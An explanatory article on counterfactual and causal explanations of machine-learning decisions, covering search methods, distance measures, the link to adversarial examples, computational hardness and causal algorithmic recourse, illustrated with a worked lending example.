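# Counterfactual and Causal Explanations of AI Decisions

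## What are counterfactual and causal explanations of an AI decision?

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's decision describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A causal explanation identifies which factors produced the decision, using evidence of what happens when someone changes them. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. They build on a much older literature in philosophy and statistics about what it means for one thing to cause another.

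Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard example. A lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. In general form, the explanation says that the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. They want the change to be small, though not always the smallest possible, since the smallest may involve something the person cannot alter, and several different changes may be more useful to her than one. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace the idea to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost on a classifier that labelled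 websites as adult content or not. That paper explained a website's label with a list of words on the site without which the classifier would have given it the other label.

### Black boxes

A black box is a system that people can run on chosen inputs but whose inner workings they cannot access or cannot understand. A credit bureau may keep a simple formula secret, while the engineers of a large neural network can print out every number in it and still find no reason that a person could follow. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity depends on who is looking. A model may be clear to its developers but opaque to the doctor who relies on it, or its arithmetic may be plain while nobody knows what it means scientifically, if anything.

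Anyone with access to an AI system can examine its behaviour by submitting an input, noting the output, then changing the input and submitting it again. A counterfactual explanation needs nothing more than this, which is most of its appeal. Wachter and colleagues point out that it describes how a decision depends on facts outside the algorithm, without describing the algorithm's internal state, which may involve millions of interdependent variables.

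Suppose a lender's system adds an applicant's income to four times her savings, both in thousands, and approves the loan when the total is at least 72. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 has a total of 60, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models are seldom this simple, and a real applicant would probably see only the refusal. But because we know the rule here, we can check any explanation of the refusal against it.

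### Seeing, doing and imagining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to distinguish observing a value from setting it. Air pressure drives both the needle and the storm, so a falling needle is good reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger moves only the needle, so its new position gives no information about the weather.

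Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who built much of the formal theory of causation, adds to these another kind of question, about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches the kinds of question to seeing, doing and imagining. Asking what a symptom indicates about a disease is an example of seeing. Asking whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin is an example of doing, and asking afterward whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache is an example of imagining.

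A dice game from the same chapter makes the differences easy to compute. Someone rolls two dice out of sight, and a screen displays only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. What is the chance that the difference is zero when the sum on the screen is 7? For an onlooker who sees a 7 it is nil, since two equal dice cannot add up to an odd number. For someone who has rigged the display of the sum to read 7 whatever the dice do, it is one in six, the ordinary chance of a double. Pearl's notation marks the rigging with the word "do":

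P(Y = 0 | X = 7) = 0, but P(Y = 0 | do(X = 7)) = 1/6.

Suppose a roll is over and the screen showed a sum of 2 and a difference of 0. What would the difference have been if someone had rigged the sum to read 7? To answer, we infer from the screen that both dice landed on one, change the sum to 7, and work out the difference from those same dice. It would certainly still have been 0. The probability of a zero difference when the sum reads 7 is therefore 0 if we only observe the sum, 1/6 if we set it, and 1 if we ask what would have happened had it been set on this particular roll, given what we already know about it.

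Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every causal system, observation alone does not determine what an action would do, and experiments alone do not determine what would have happened in a particular past case. More data of the same kind does not help. Someone who has only a lender's records, with some of the inputs missing, is limited to observation. In those records, refusals may be correlated with a certain postcode only because the postcode is correlated with something else that the lender uses.

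Counterfactual questions are easier to answer about an AI system than about a medical treatment if we have access to the system, because submitting a chosen input is already an intervention. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it from the same patient at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and according to Shmueli and colleagues, it is why causal studies generally report averages over groups, while counterfactual explanations of software concern one individual. We can run a deterministic program twice on the same applicant's record, changing one entry the second time, and see exactly what it would have returned. (If the program draws random numbers, the second run has to reuse the draws of the first.) The result is easy to get and certain, but it only shows the effect of changing the record, not of changing anything about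 the applicant.

### Models made of equations

The standard tool for such reasoning is the structural causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues formally define it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables whose values the model determines; a function for each of these determined variables, giving how it depends on the others and on the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the dice game, the dice are the background variables, and the model determines the two numbers on the screen.

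The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) builds one for a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level and flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

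An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value. Suppose a cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low regardless of the gas. The line for the flame becomes flame = 1, and the other lines stay the same. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention changes a variable's effects and not its causes. For the same reason, the equations can't be read in both directions like those in school algebra. The last line implies that with a lower flame the meat would have been rare, but not that with rarer meat the flame would have been lower.

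### Three ideas of a cause

The oldest test in use is the but-for test, under which a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred but for that factor. Courts apply it to injuries. David Hume wrote down a version in 1748 but did not develop it, and the philosopher David Lewis made it into a theory in 1973. In that theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event depends causally on an earlier one if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. Lewis determines whether such a claim is true by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. "Had A been so, C would have been so" is true when some world with both A and C is more like the actual one than any world with A but without C.

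Lewis also ruled out reasoning backward from an effect to its causes. When we suppose that a barometer had not dropped, we keep the past as it was up to about the moment of that change, so the pressure still falls and the storm still comes. Pushing the needle by hand gives the same result. Without this rule, one could argue that if the barometer had not dropped, the pressure could not have dropped either, so there would have been no storm, and the barometer therefore caused the storm. The plain test still fails when a backup cause was ready to produce the same outcome, a problem the field has worked on ever since. Philosophers also never settled how to measure the similarity of worlds. Wachter and colleagues adopted the phrase "closest possible world" without settling this question, and they leave the measure of distance to be chosen case by case.

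James Woodward, a philosopher of science, starts instead from the practical use of causes to change things. On his account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and he sets strict conditions on what counts as an intervention. It must take over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, nor come from anything that affects Y by such a route. It must also leave Y's other causes alone, except any on the path from X to Y. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, since being handed a pill can help a patient even if the drug does nothing. Tests of image classifiers can break it too. Blacking out part of a picture to see whether the classifier depended on that part also adds a black square, and the classifier may react to the square.

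Critics objected that an account like this is circular, because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward concedes that he has not reduced causation to anything else. He replies that testing whether X causes Y requires knowing other causal facts, mainly how X was changed, but not the fact being tested, which is why experiments can establish new causal facts. This reply works well for AI systems, since the person running the test usually knows exactly how the input was changed. The account also does not require that people be able to intervene. It counts the Moon as a cause of the tides because the tides would change if something moved the Moon, even though nobody can.

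People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that many explanations have this contrastive form. *Can Counterfactuals Provide AI Explainability?* (Chang, 2020) describes a chess program that moves a pawn but would have moved its knight if the opponent's queen had been in play. The queen's absence explains why the program moved the pawn rather than the knight, but it may not explain why it moved the pawn rather than the bishop. When a lender can only approve or refuse a loan, the person asking doesn't need to state the alternative. But a car that brakes could have swerved, slowed down or carried on, so anyone who asks why it braked has to say which of these they have in mind.

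### The model and the world

"Why did the system decide this?" can mean two different causal questions. The first is how the model's output depends on its inputs. The second is how those inputs depend on each other and on what a person does in the world. Much of the confusion in the field comes from answering one question when somebody has asked the other.

In the lending example, the formula is enough to answer the question about the model completely, because the total depends only on income and savings, in fixed proportions. It is not enough to answer the question about the world, such as whether a person who starts to earn more also starts to save more, or whether she would have to run down her savings to train for the better job. Running the lender's system repeatedly cannot answer these questions either, because the system takes whatever figures it gets and has no part in how they came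 about.

Wachter and colleagues say that their explanations require no knowledge of the world's causal structure, and compare them to statements about what a person believes. If somebody trusts an acquaintance more because he thinks the acquaintance is a Capricorn, the statement "If you did not think him a Capricorn, you would trust him less" is true and explains the trust, but it implies nothing about people born in January. Afroogh and colleagues think that users seldom keep this distinction in mind. They argue that explanations of AI describe the model by default, but that words such as "reason" and "decision factor" invite people to hear claims about the world. In their example, age comes out as important in a model of loan default. Age may have no bearing on default, and the model may use it only to correct other figures that vary with age. In that case, a reader who concludes from a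 correct description of the model that older (or younger) people default more would be wrong.

A feature can strongly affect an outcome yet matter little to a model that predicts it, and the reverse can also happen. *FADO* (2026), a method for estimating how manipulating a feature would change an outcome, includes small test cases that show the difference. In one, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. A predictive model that has the second feature gains little from the first, so a standard importance score ranks the first near the bottom, although changing it in the world would have a large effect. In another case, the feature is a consequence of the outcome. It may predict the outcome very well, as unpaid-bill reminders predict money trouble, but changing it would not change the outcome. Both cases concern the real outcome rather than the model's prediction of it,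 and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats this distinction as a precondition for any causal reading of a model. For example, a lender's score is a prediction of repayment, so a change that raises an applicant's score need not make the applicant more likely to repay.

Researchers often assume away the question about the world. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats a classifier as a causal model with two levels, inputs and output, in which no input influences another. This makes the analysis tractable. According to the paper, the assumption may be false for tabular data, and the results may then be inaccurate. This is a concern for lending because loan applications are tabular data.

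Karimi (2026), in *Position*, takes the opposite view. He argues that every explanation should aim at the true causal model of the relevant system, and that explainable AI has made little progress because it hardly tries to find that model. He offers a proof that such a model suffices to answer every kind of explanatory question on his list. This is less surprising than it sounds, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model. His advice to decide first what is being explained is more useful. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about how the system weighs its inputs is about the model. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision. It is the hard one because the person asking intends to act, and her actions can change the inputs to the lender's formula only by changing her actual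 circumstances.

The explanation needed therefore depends on who is asking. Wachter and colleagues list three things that the person affected by a decision may want: to understand it, to find grounds for contesting it, or to learn what to change to get a better one. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned an accidental pattern in its training data, which is mostly a question about the model. An accident investigator needs to know which of the many factors present actually caused a single past event. A regulator wants evidence to hold the system's operator to account, including for decisions that nobody has complained about.

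## How is the smallest change that would alter a decision found?

A developer trains a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the known answers. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a chosen target. In other words, they look for the input x′ that minimises

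λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x the original input, y′ the target score and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The weight λ sets how much a miss matters compared with a move. They solve the problem for a low λ, raise λ, and solve it again, until the score is close enough to the target.

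The lending example shows why λ has to rise. Our applicant's total is 40 + 4 × 5 = 60, and she needs 72. Suppose for now that only income can change, and that each extra thousand counts as a distance of 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the best compromise is a rise of 7, which leaves her five points short. At 0.05 the best rise is 11, and at 0.5 it is 11.9. The answer creeps toward 12 without reaching it, so somebody has to decide what counts as close enough. (Many later methods put the weight on the distance instead, and then it has to fall.)

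Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser that can train the model also seems to work for this search. The optimiser can get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a better point exists elsewhere, so they start it from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### What counts as small

Our applicant can get the loan by raising her income by 12 or her savings by 3. The savings change is numerically smaller, but a thousand in savings is not the same sort of quantity as a thousand in income, and incomes usually vary much more from person to person than savings do.

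Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature typically varies in the data. Suppose five people have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90. The median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those distances is 10. It would still be 10 if the richest person earned 900, which is the reason for using medians. If the deviation is 10 for income and 2 for savings, an income change of 12 becomes 12/10 = 1.2 and a savings change of 3 becomes 3/2 = 1.5, so the income change counts as smaller.

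Both calculations use the same applicant and the same lender's rule, so only the choice of distance measure determines which explanation she gets. The explanation would switch back if the deviation of savings were above 2.5, as it might be in another bank's data. The scaling also assumes that a feature is easy for one person to change if it varies a lot between people, which is not true of height.

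They also add up the absolute changes rather than their squares. Squaring makes one big change count for more than several small ones with the same total, so minimizing the squared distance spreads the change over many features. Under the lending rule, the smallest unscaled squared distance comes from raising income by about 0.7 and savings by about 2.8. Those changes would get her the loan, but a single change is easier to explain.

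Their main test case is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to be different for each student's prediction to be exactly average. At first the search returned students with a race of 0.3 or −0.4, because the data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black and nothing kept the search to those two values. They fixed this by running it once with each value and keeping the closer result. For one black student, the three distances then gave these answers:

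| | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared distance, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared distance, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute distance, scaled by median deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled version changes GPA the most because GPA has such a narrow range that even an absurd change looks small. For another student, it proposed a GPA of −1.6. Under all three distances, the search changed both black students' race to white, which shows that the network depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores it. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, so someone who saw only those might wrongly conclude that race made no difference.

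In a second case, a network scored the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight variables, and the search looked for the smallest change that would bring each woman's score to 0.5. One woman would have scored 0.5 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. For another, both glucose and insulin would have had to be different. A doctor might find this informative, but a patient can't simply choose her insulin level.

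### What makes a counterfactual good

Closeness is therefore only one of several properties that researchers want:

- Validity: the system really does give the other decision. Raising the applicant's income by 11.9 fails this test.
- Closeness: the total change is small under the chosen distance.
- Sparsity: few features change, however large each change is.
- Plausibility: the hypothetical input resembles cases that could really occur, unlike a student with a negative GPA.
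- Actionability: the person can bring the change about. Nobody can become ten years younger.
- Diversity: if there are several counterfactuals, they differ from each other.

Diversity conflicts with closeness to the original, because a set of answers can only become more diverse by including some that are further away. Strict limits on what may change can also leave no valid answer.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. The method searches for several diverse counterfactuals at once. It minimizes the average miss from the desired output plus half the average distance from the original input, minus a diversity score. The score is the determinant of a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + D) for each pair of counterfactuals, where D is the distance between them. For two counterfactuals, this is 1 −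 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Moving them further apart therefore soon adds little to the score, while the penalty for distance from the original input keeps growing.

DiCE also uses a different penalty for missing the target score. The squared term above penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short, whereas DiCE's penalty drops to zero once the score passes the threshold by a set margin. After the search, DiCE keeps undoing small changes to numerical features as long as the new decision holds, so that the final answers change fewer features.

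Mothilal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all the changes it proposed altered the model's decision, even when they asked for ten at a time. On loans from the online lender LendingClub, the proposed changes were up to eleven times as diverse as those from competing methods. They were also further from the original input, as one would expect.

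Some counterfactuals would be strange advice. For a LendingClub borrower whom the model expected to default, all four counterfactuals improved the loan's grade from D to A or B, but LendingClub assigns that grade. One of them also cut the borrower's income by more than 8,000 dollars. For a single 22-year-old woman on a low income, one counterfactual was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can forbid changes to particular features, but only those they think of in advance. Bad combinations are harder to rule out because features affect each other. Over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age.

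### A path through real cases

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object to the idea of the closest possible world. The closest input with a different decision may be unlike anybody in the data. Classifiers are less reliable where data are thin, especially near a decision boundary, so a loan applicant who changes to match that input might get the loan and then default on it. Even a realistic target may be out of reach for the person. In their example, a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary, which he could hardly do without first gaining skills.

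FACE links each record in the training data to others close to it. The length of each link depends on the distance between the two records and how crowded the space between them is. In the experiments, the distance is multiplied by the negative logarithm of the density, so a link between records a distance of 1 apart has a length of about 0.7 where the density is 0.5, but 4.6 where it is 0.01. FACE removes links that nobody could follow, such as those between people of different sexes, and an applicant can remove more, for instance if he is unwilling to get divorced. The possible destinations are records that get the desired decision with enough confidence and lie in a crowded enough region. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the shortest route from the applicant's record to one of them.

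FACE may therefore pass over a nearby destination for a more distant one whose route is more densely populated with records. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied it to images of handwritten digits, it turned a zero into an eight through a series of gradually changing zeros, all real images from the data. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so its users worked with only a sample of the data. Another limitation is that the records along a route usually belong to different people at one point in time. They show that such people exist, but not that anybody ever moved from one person's situation to the next.

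Newer methods build such requirements into the search or even into the model. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines hard constraints that domain experts specify with soft ones that the method infers from the data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains the classifier itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and respect the user's limits on what can change. This may well be a good way to build a lending model, but it doesn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

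### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output, such as a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Attackers usually look for the smallest change that flips the output, as Wachter and colleagues do. They acknowledge the similarity and call one well-known attack "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are. They considered models whose score is roughly linear near the input, with a list of slopes w, one for each feature. If the score is m short of the target, then under squared distance and with suitable settings the Wachter method changes the input by

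m · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The attack called DeepFool makes exactly the same change. In the lending example the slopes are 1 and 4 and the shortfall is 12, so the formula gives 12/17 for income and 48/17 for savings. These are the 0.7 and 2.8 from before.

They then compared how counterfactual methods and attacks ranked features by the size of the change, using models of income and bail decisions. The average rank correlations, where 1 means an identical ranking, were 0.90 to 1.00 between methods of the same family and as low as 0.63 between families. The setup makes the two families look more similar because, to be fair to the attacks, they let every feature change, including those no applicant could alter.

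Browne and Swift argue in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They say the difference is that people can understand a change in income but not a change in a thousand pixel values. Freiesleben disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), arguing that an adversarial example has to be an error but a counterfactual doesn't. A classifier of handwritten digits that was always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because the image closest to a given 3 that it labeled as a 9 would really be a 9.

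Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to give sensible answers for loans and errors for images. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns. A small change to a photograph that moves it toward another label usually produces a pattern outside that part, where the model has had no training and its label is unreliable. A loan application has few features, and the relations between them are simpler than those between pixels.

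His argument seems conceptually right, but it is hard to apply to lending. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which counts as an attack because the record is false. But a counterfactual may instead involve an honest change, such as paying off a credit card. The model is then wrong to approve the loan if a person with the changed record would not repay it, and nobody can check this because that person doesn't exist.

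### Ways of searching, and why the best answer can be out of reach

The most common way to minimise an objective like the one above is gradient search. It uses the slope of the score in each feature to decide which way to move the input, and repeats this until no step helps. This normally requires access to the model's internals. Mothilal and colleagues say that DiCE needs this access, and leave fully black-box models to later work. An outsider who can see the score could estimate the slopes by making many small changes to the input. Seeing only "approved" or "refused" is not enough, because almost every small change leaves the decision the same.

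Searches that use only queries avoid this problem. One could try our applicant with an income of 80 (approved), then 60 (approved), 50 (refused) and 55 (approved), and close in on 52 by repeated halving. With many features this becomes unmanageable, so researchers often use genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate inputs, combine and alter the best ones, and discard the rest. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes the CFNOW method, which first finds any input that flips the decision and then refines it. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that evolutionary methods such as genetic algorithms are the usual choice for decision trees and for features that are categories rather than numbers, where there is no slope to follow. Neither these methods nor gradient search can generally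 guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists.

An exact solver can find the smallest change that would alter a decision. It takes the model as a set of equations, adds constraints for validity, plausibility and actionability, and returns the closest input that meets them all. The solver needs the complete model and can be slow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a recent method that builds a geometric index of the model's decisions in advance, after which each answer takes milliseconds.

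Artelt and colleagues collected proofs of how hard the exact problem is to solve. For a single linear classifier or a decision tree, the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For the usual kind of neural network, and for groups of models that vote, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The problem is hard even when the voting models are all linear classifiers. Adding a plausibility check to a single linear classifier also makes it hard, at least when the check is a neural network.

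Their own theorems, from January 2026, concern approximate answers. They prove that for neural networks with even one hidden layer, no fast algorithm always gets within, say, twice the best possible value of the Wachter objective, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too. The same holds for ten times the best value, or for a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also prove it for sums of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models.

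A small construction shows why. It starts from a logic puzzle that is NP-hard, which is to find yes-or-no values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C". A network takes the values as inputs and has one hidden unit for each condition, which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's output is the number of failures times an enormous number, and the counterfactual must bring that output to zero. If the puzzle has a solution, the lowest value of the objective is modest, since it includes only the penalty for changing some inputs. Any input that is not a solution has an enormous value. An algorithm guaranteed to come within even a very large factor of the lowest value would therefore have to find a solution whenever there is one.

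Artelt and colleagues make clear that these results cover only the worst case and yes-or-no inputs. Real lending models are not built to encode logic puzzles. For continuous features such as income, little is known in general about how hard the problem is. They suggest that researchers aim for a reasonable counterfactual instead of insisting on the closest one.

In practice, "the smallest change" usually means the smallest change a program found, which may not be the smallest possible. Freiesleben points out that this can mislead. Suppose the closest counterfactual for a woman who was refused is a higher salary, but a less careful search returns a higher salary together with a change of gender from female to male. Those changes would reverse the decision, but they make gender look like part of the reason for the refusal when it may have played no role. Anyone with access to the system can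 catch this error by changing the gender back and checking whether she is still approved.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Even a perfect search does not settle what the resulting explanation guarantees. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that an explanation method might have and prove which of them are compatible. From these results they derive five kinds of counterfactual. Their running example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

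| Kind | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every case with this decision has | For the beach: hot |
| Local necessary reason | Values in this case that cannot change without changing the decision, if the rest stays the same | For the mountains on a mild day with a climber: mild |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out this decision in every case | Against the mountains: reading |
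| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only values that this case lacks | Against the cinema on a freezing day with a reader: hot |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision if the rest of this case stays the same | Against the cinema on a freezing day with a reader: skiing |

"Sufficient" here means enough to overturn the decision, not enough to produce it. Skiing is only a credulous reason, because it changes the decision from the cinema to the mountains on a freezing day but not on a mild one.

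Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and of Mothilal and colleagues, produce the credulous kind. The advice to our applicant to raise her savings to 8 is also of this kind. It works with an income of 40, but if her income fell to 30, her total would be 62 and the lender would refuse her again. Savings of 18 would get her the loan at any income, since four times 18 is 72. This is a much stronger guarantee, but she would have to save another 13 thousand instead of 3. Amgoud and Cooper think that people would prefer necessary reasons where these exist, because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. Such reasons will seldom exist for quantities like income, because "if your income had not been 40" also covers an income of 35, at which the lender would still refuse her.

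They list seven combinations of properties that no method can have for every classifier and every case. All seven include always returning an answer. Some are impossible almost by definition. For instance, an explanation can't consist only of values that the person has and also only of values that she lacks, unless it is empty. A less obvious result is that no method can always return an answer, use only new values, and guarantee that those values change the decision whatever the rest of the record contains. For example, a system with two yes-or-no inputs might refuse both (yes, no) and (no, yes) and approve the rest. For someone with (yes, no), the only new values are "no" for the first input and "yes" for the second. Both occur in (no, yes), which the system also refuses, so they don't guarantee an approval, either separately or together.

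A method can always give an answer that carries the guarantee if it may include values the person already has. It would then tell our applicant that she needs an income of 40 and savings of 8. Meeting both is certain to get her the loan under the lender's rule, because the rule considers nothing else.

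## When does a counterfactual need a causal model of the world?

The lender in our example would approve the applicant if her record showed an income of 52 and savings of 5. Whether "Raise your income by 12" is good advice also depends on how earning more would affect her savings, and the lender's formula does not cover that effect.

Recourse is an action that a person can take to get a better decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. An action is an intervention in the world, so it also changes whatever depends on the thing that the person changes. They therefore search for the action that requires the least effort, rather than the nearest approved record, and use a structural causal model to work out the result of each action.

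### Three steps

The calculation has the same form as the last question about the dice in the first section:

1. Infer the person's unobserved factors from her record.
2. Apply the action, by replacing the equation of the feature that she changes.
3. Recompute everything that depends on that feature, keeping the unobserved factors as they were.

Suppose that savings equal 0.1 times income plus a personal term, which covers everything else that affects savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. Our applicant's savings of 5 are 0.1 × 40 plus 1, so her personal term is 1. If she raises her income by r, her savings become 5 + 0.1r, and her total rises from 60 to 60 + 1.4r. It reaches 72 when r is about 8.6. Earning 12 more, as advised, would get her the loan, but that raise is 40% larger than the one she needs.

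The error can also go the other way. If better-paid jobs in her field are in expensive cities, the coefficient might be −0.1. Her personal term is then 9, and her total after the raise is only 60 + 0.6r.

| Effect of income on savings | Personal term | Total after a rise of 12 | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 76.8 | 8.6 |
| none | 5 | 72 | 12 |
| −0.1 | 9 | 67.2 (refused) | 20 |

Karimi and colleagues prove that feature-by-feature advice is guaranteed to work in general only if nothing else in the record depends on the features the person changes. The advice to save 3 more meets this condition, because income does not depend on savings in this model. When other features do depend on the ones she changes, she has to hold them still herself, which may be expensive or impossible. They also prove that, given the same possible actions and measure of cost, the best causal advice never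 costs more than feature-by-feature advice that works.

They tried this on a German credit data set. A model rated a 32-year-old man a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. The causal method's advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this would take 42% less effort. For 50 such people, feature-by-feature advice required on average 39% more effort than causal advice under one credit model and 65% more under another. They estimated the causal equations by linear regression, and these figures assume the equations are right.

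The form of the action matters too. Suppose our applicant earns 4 more and also needs savings of 7. If she sets her savings to 7 whatever her income, she has to add 2. If a relative gives her money while she goes on saving a tenth of her income, the raise adds 0.4 to her savings and the gift only has to be 1.6. Some features can change only indirectly. A person can't set her credit score, for example, but it may rise when she pays off a debt. A search that treats every feature as either free or fixed can't represent such a feature.

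### What if the equations are uncertain?

Lenders do not know the true causal equations. Karimi and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, but they add that ignoring causation does not avoid the problem. Advice that treats each feature separately still assumes that the features do not affect each other or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

In a follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the changed features affect others, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, no matter how much data they have or what kind. Their proof uses an example with three features. Everyone has a hidden whole number from 0 to 10, with each number equally common. When the first two features differ, the third is 0 for people whose hidden number is 0, and 1 for everyone else.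 When the first two are equal, the third equals the hidden number under one theory and 10 minus the hidden number under a rival theory. Under both theories, the third feature is then spread evenly from 0 to 10, so they predict the same results for every survey and every experiment. A person with the record (1, 0, 0) must have the hidden number 0. If her first feature had been 0, her second would still have been 0, but her third would have been 0 under one theory and 10 under the other.

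They therefore aim for advice that works with high probability, and offer two methods. The first assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. It averages over the many functions that fit the data, and accepts an action only if the expected score clears the threshold by a safety margin. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations, and estimates the average effect of the action on people who match the applicant in every feature that the action can't affect. Both methods still require knowing which features affect which, and assume that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

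They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, using equations that they had written themselves and could check the advice against. These are the percentages of applicants for whom the recommended action really reversed the refusal:

| Basis of the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted set of linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 |
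| One fitted set of flexible equations | 41 | 87 | 92 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 94 | 95 | 100 |

The very low figures probably come from searching for the action that takes the least effort. A search that relies on one set of equations stops as soon as the predicted score reaches the threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction means the person is still refused. A safety margin increases the effort required. Under logistic regression, the average effort was 15.8 with the true equations, 18.0 with the method that averages over many equations and 23.7 with the method that averages over similar people. Averaging over many equations also loses its advantage when its assumption about noise is false. In a smaller simulation built to violate that assumption, its advice worked for 95% of people, while advice based on similar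 people worked for everyone.

Often even the direction of an effect is unknown. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data can't show whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each hypothesis fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both. They search for such actions across all the causal graphs (diagrams of which features affect which) that fit the data equally well.

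Such an action may not exist, because each additional graph can rule out more candidates, so the researchers also tried requiring success under only a given share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 refused people, this raised the number who got any advice from 341 to 436. But the number who would have got the loan by following the advice fell from 251 to 184, or from 74% to 42% of those advised. Even the strict version failed for about a quarter of the people it advised, although the researchers had supplied the correct set of graphs, which a real lender would have to estimate.

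### Keeping the laws and changing the past

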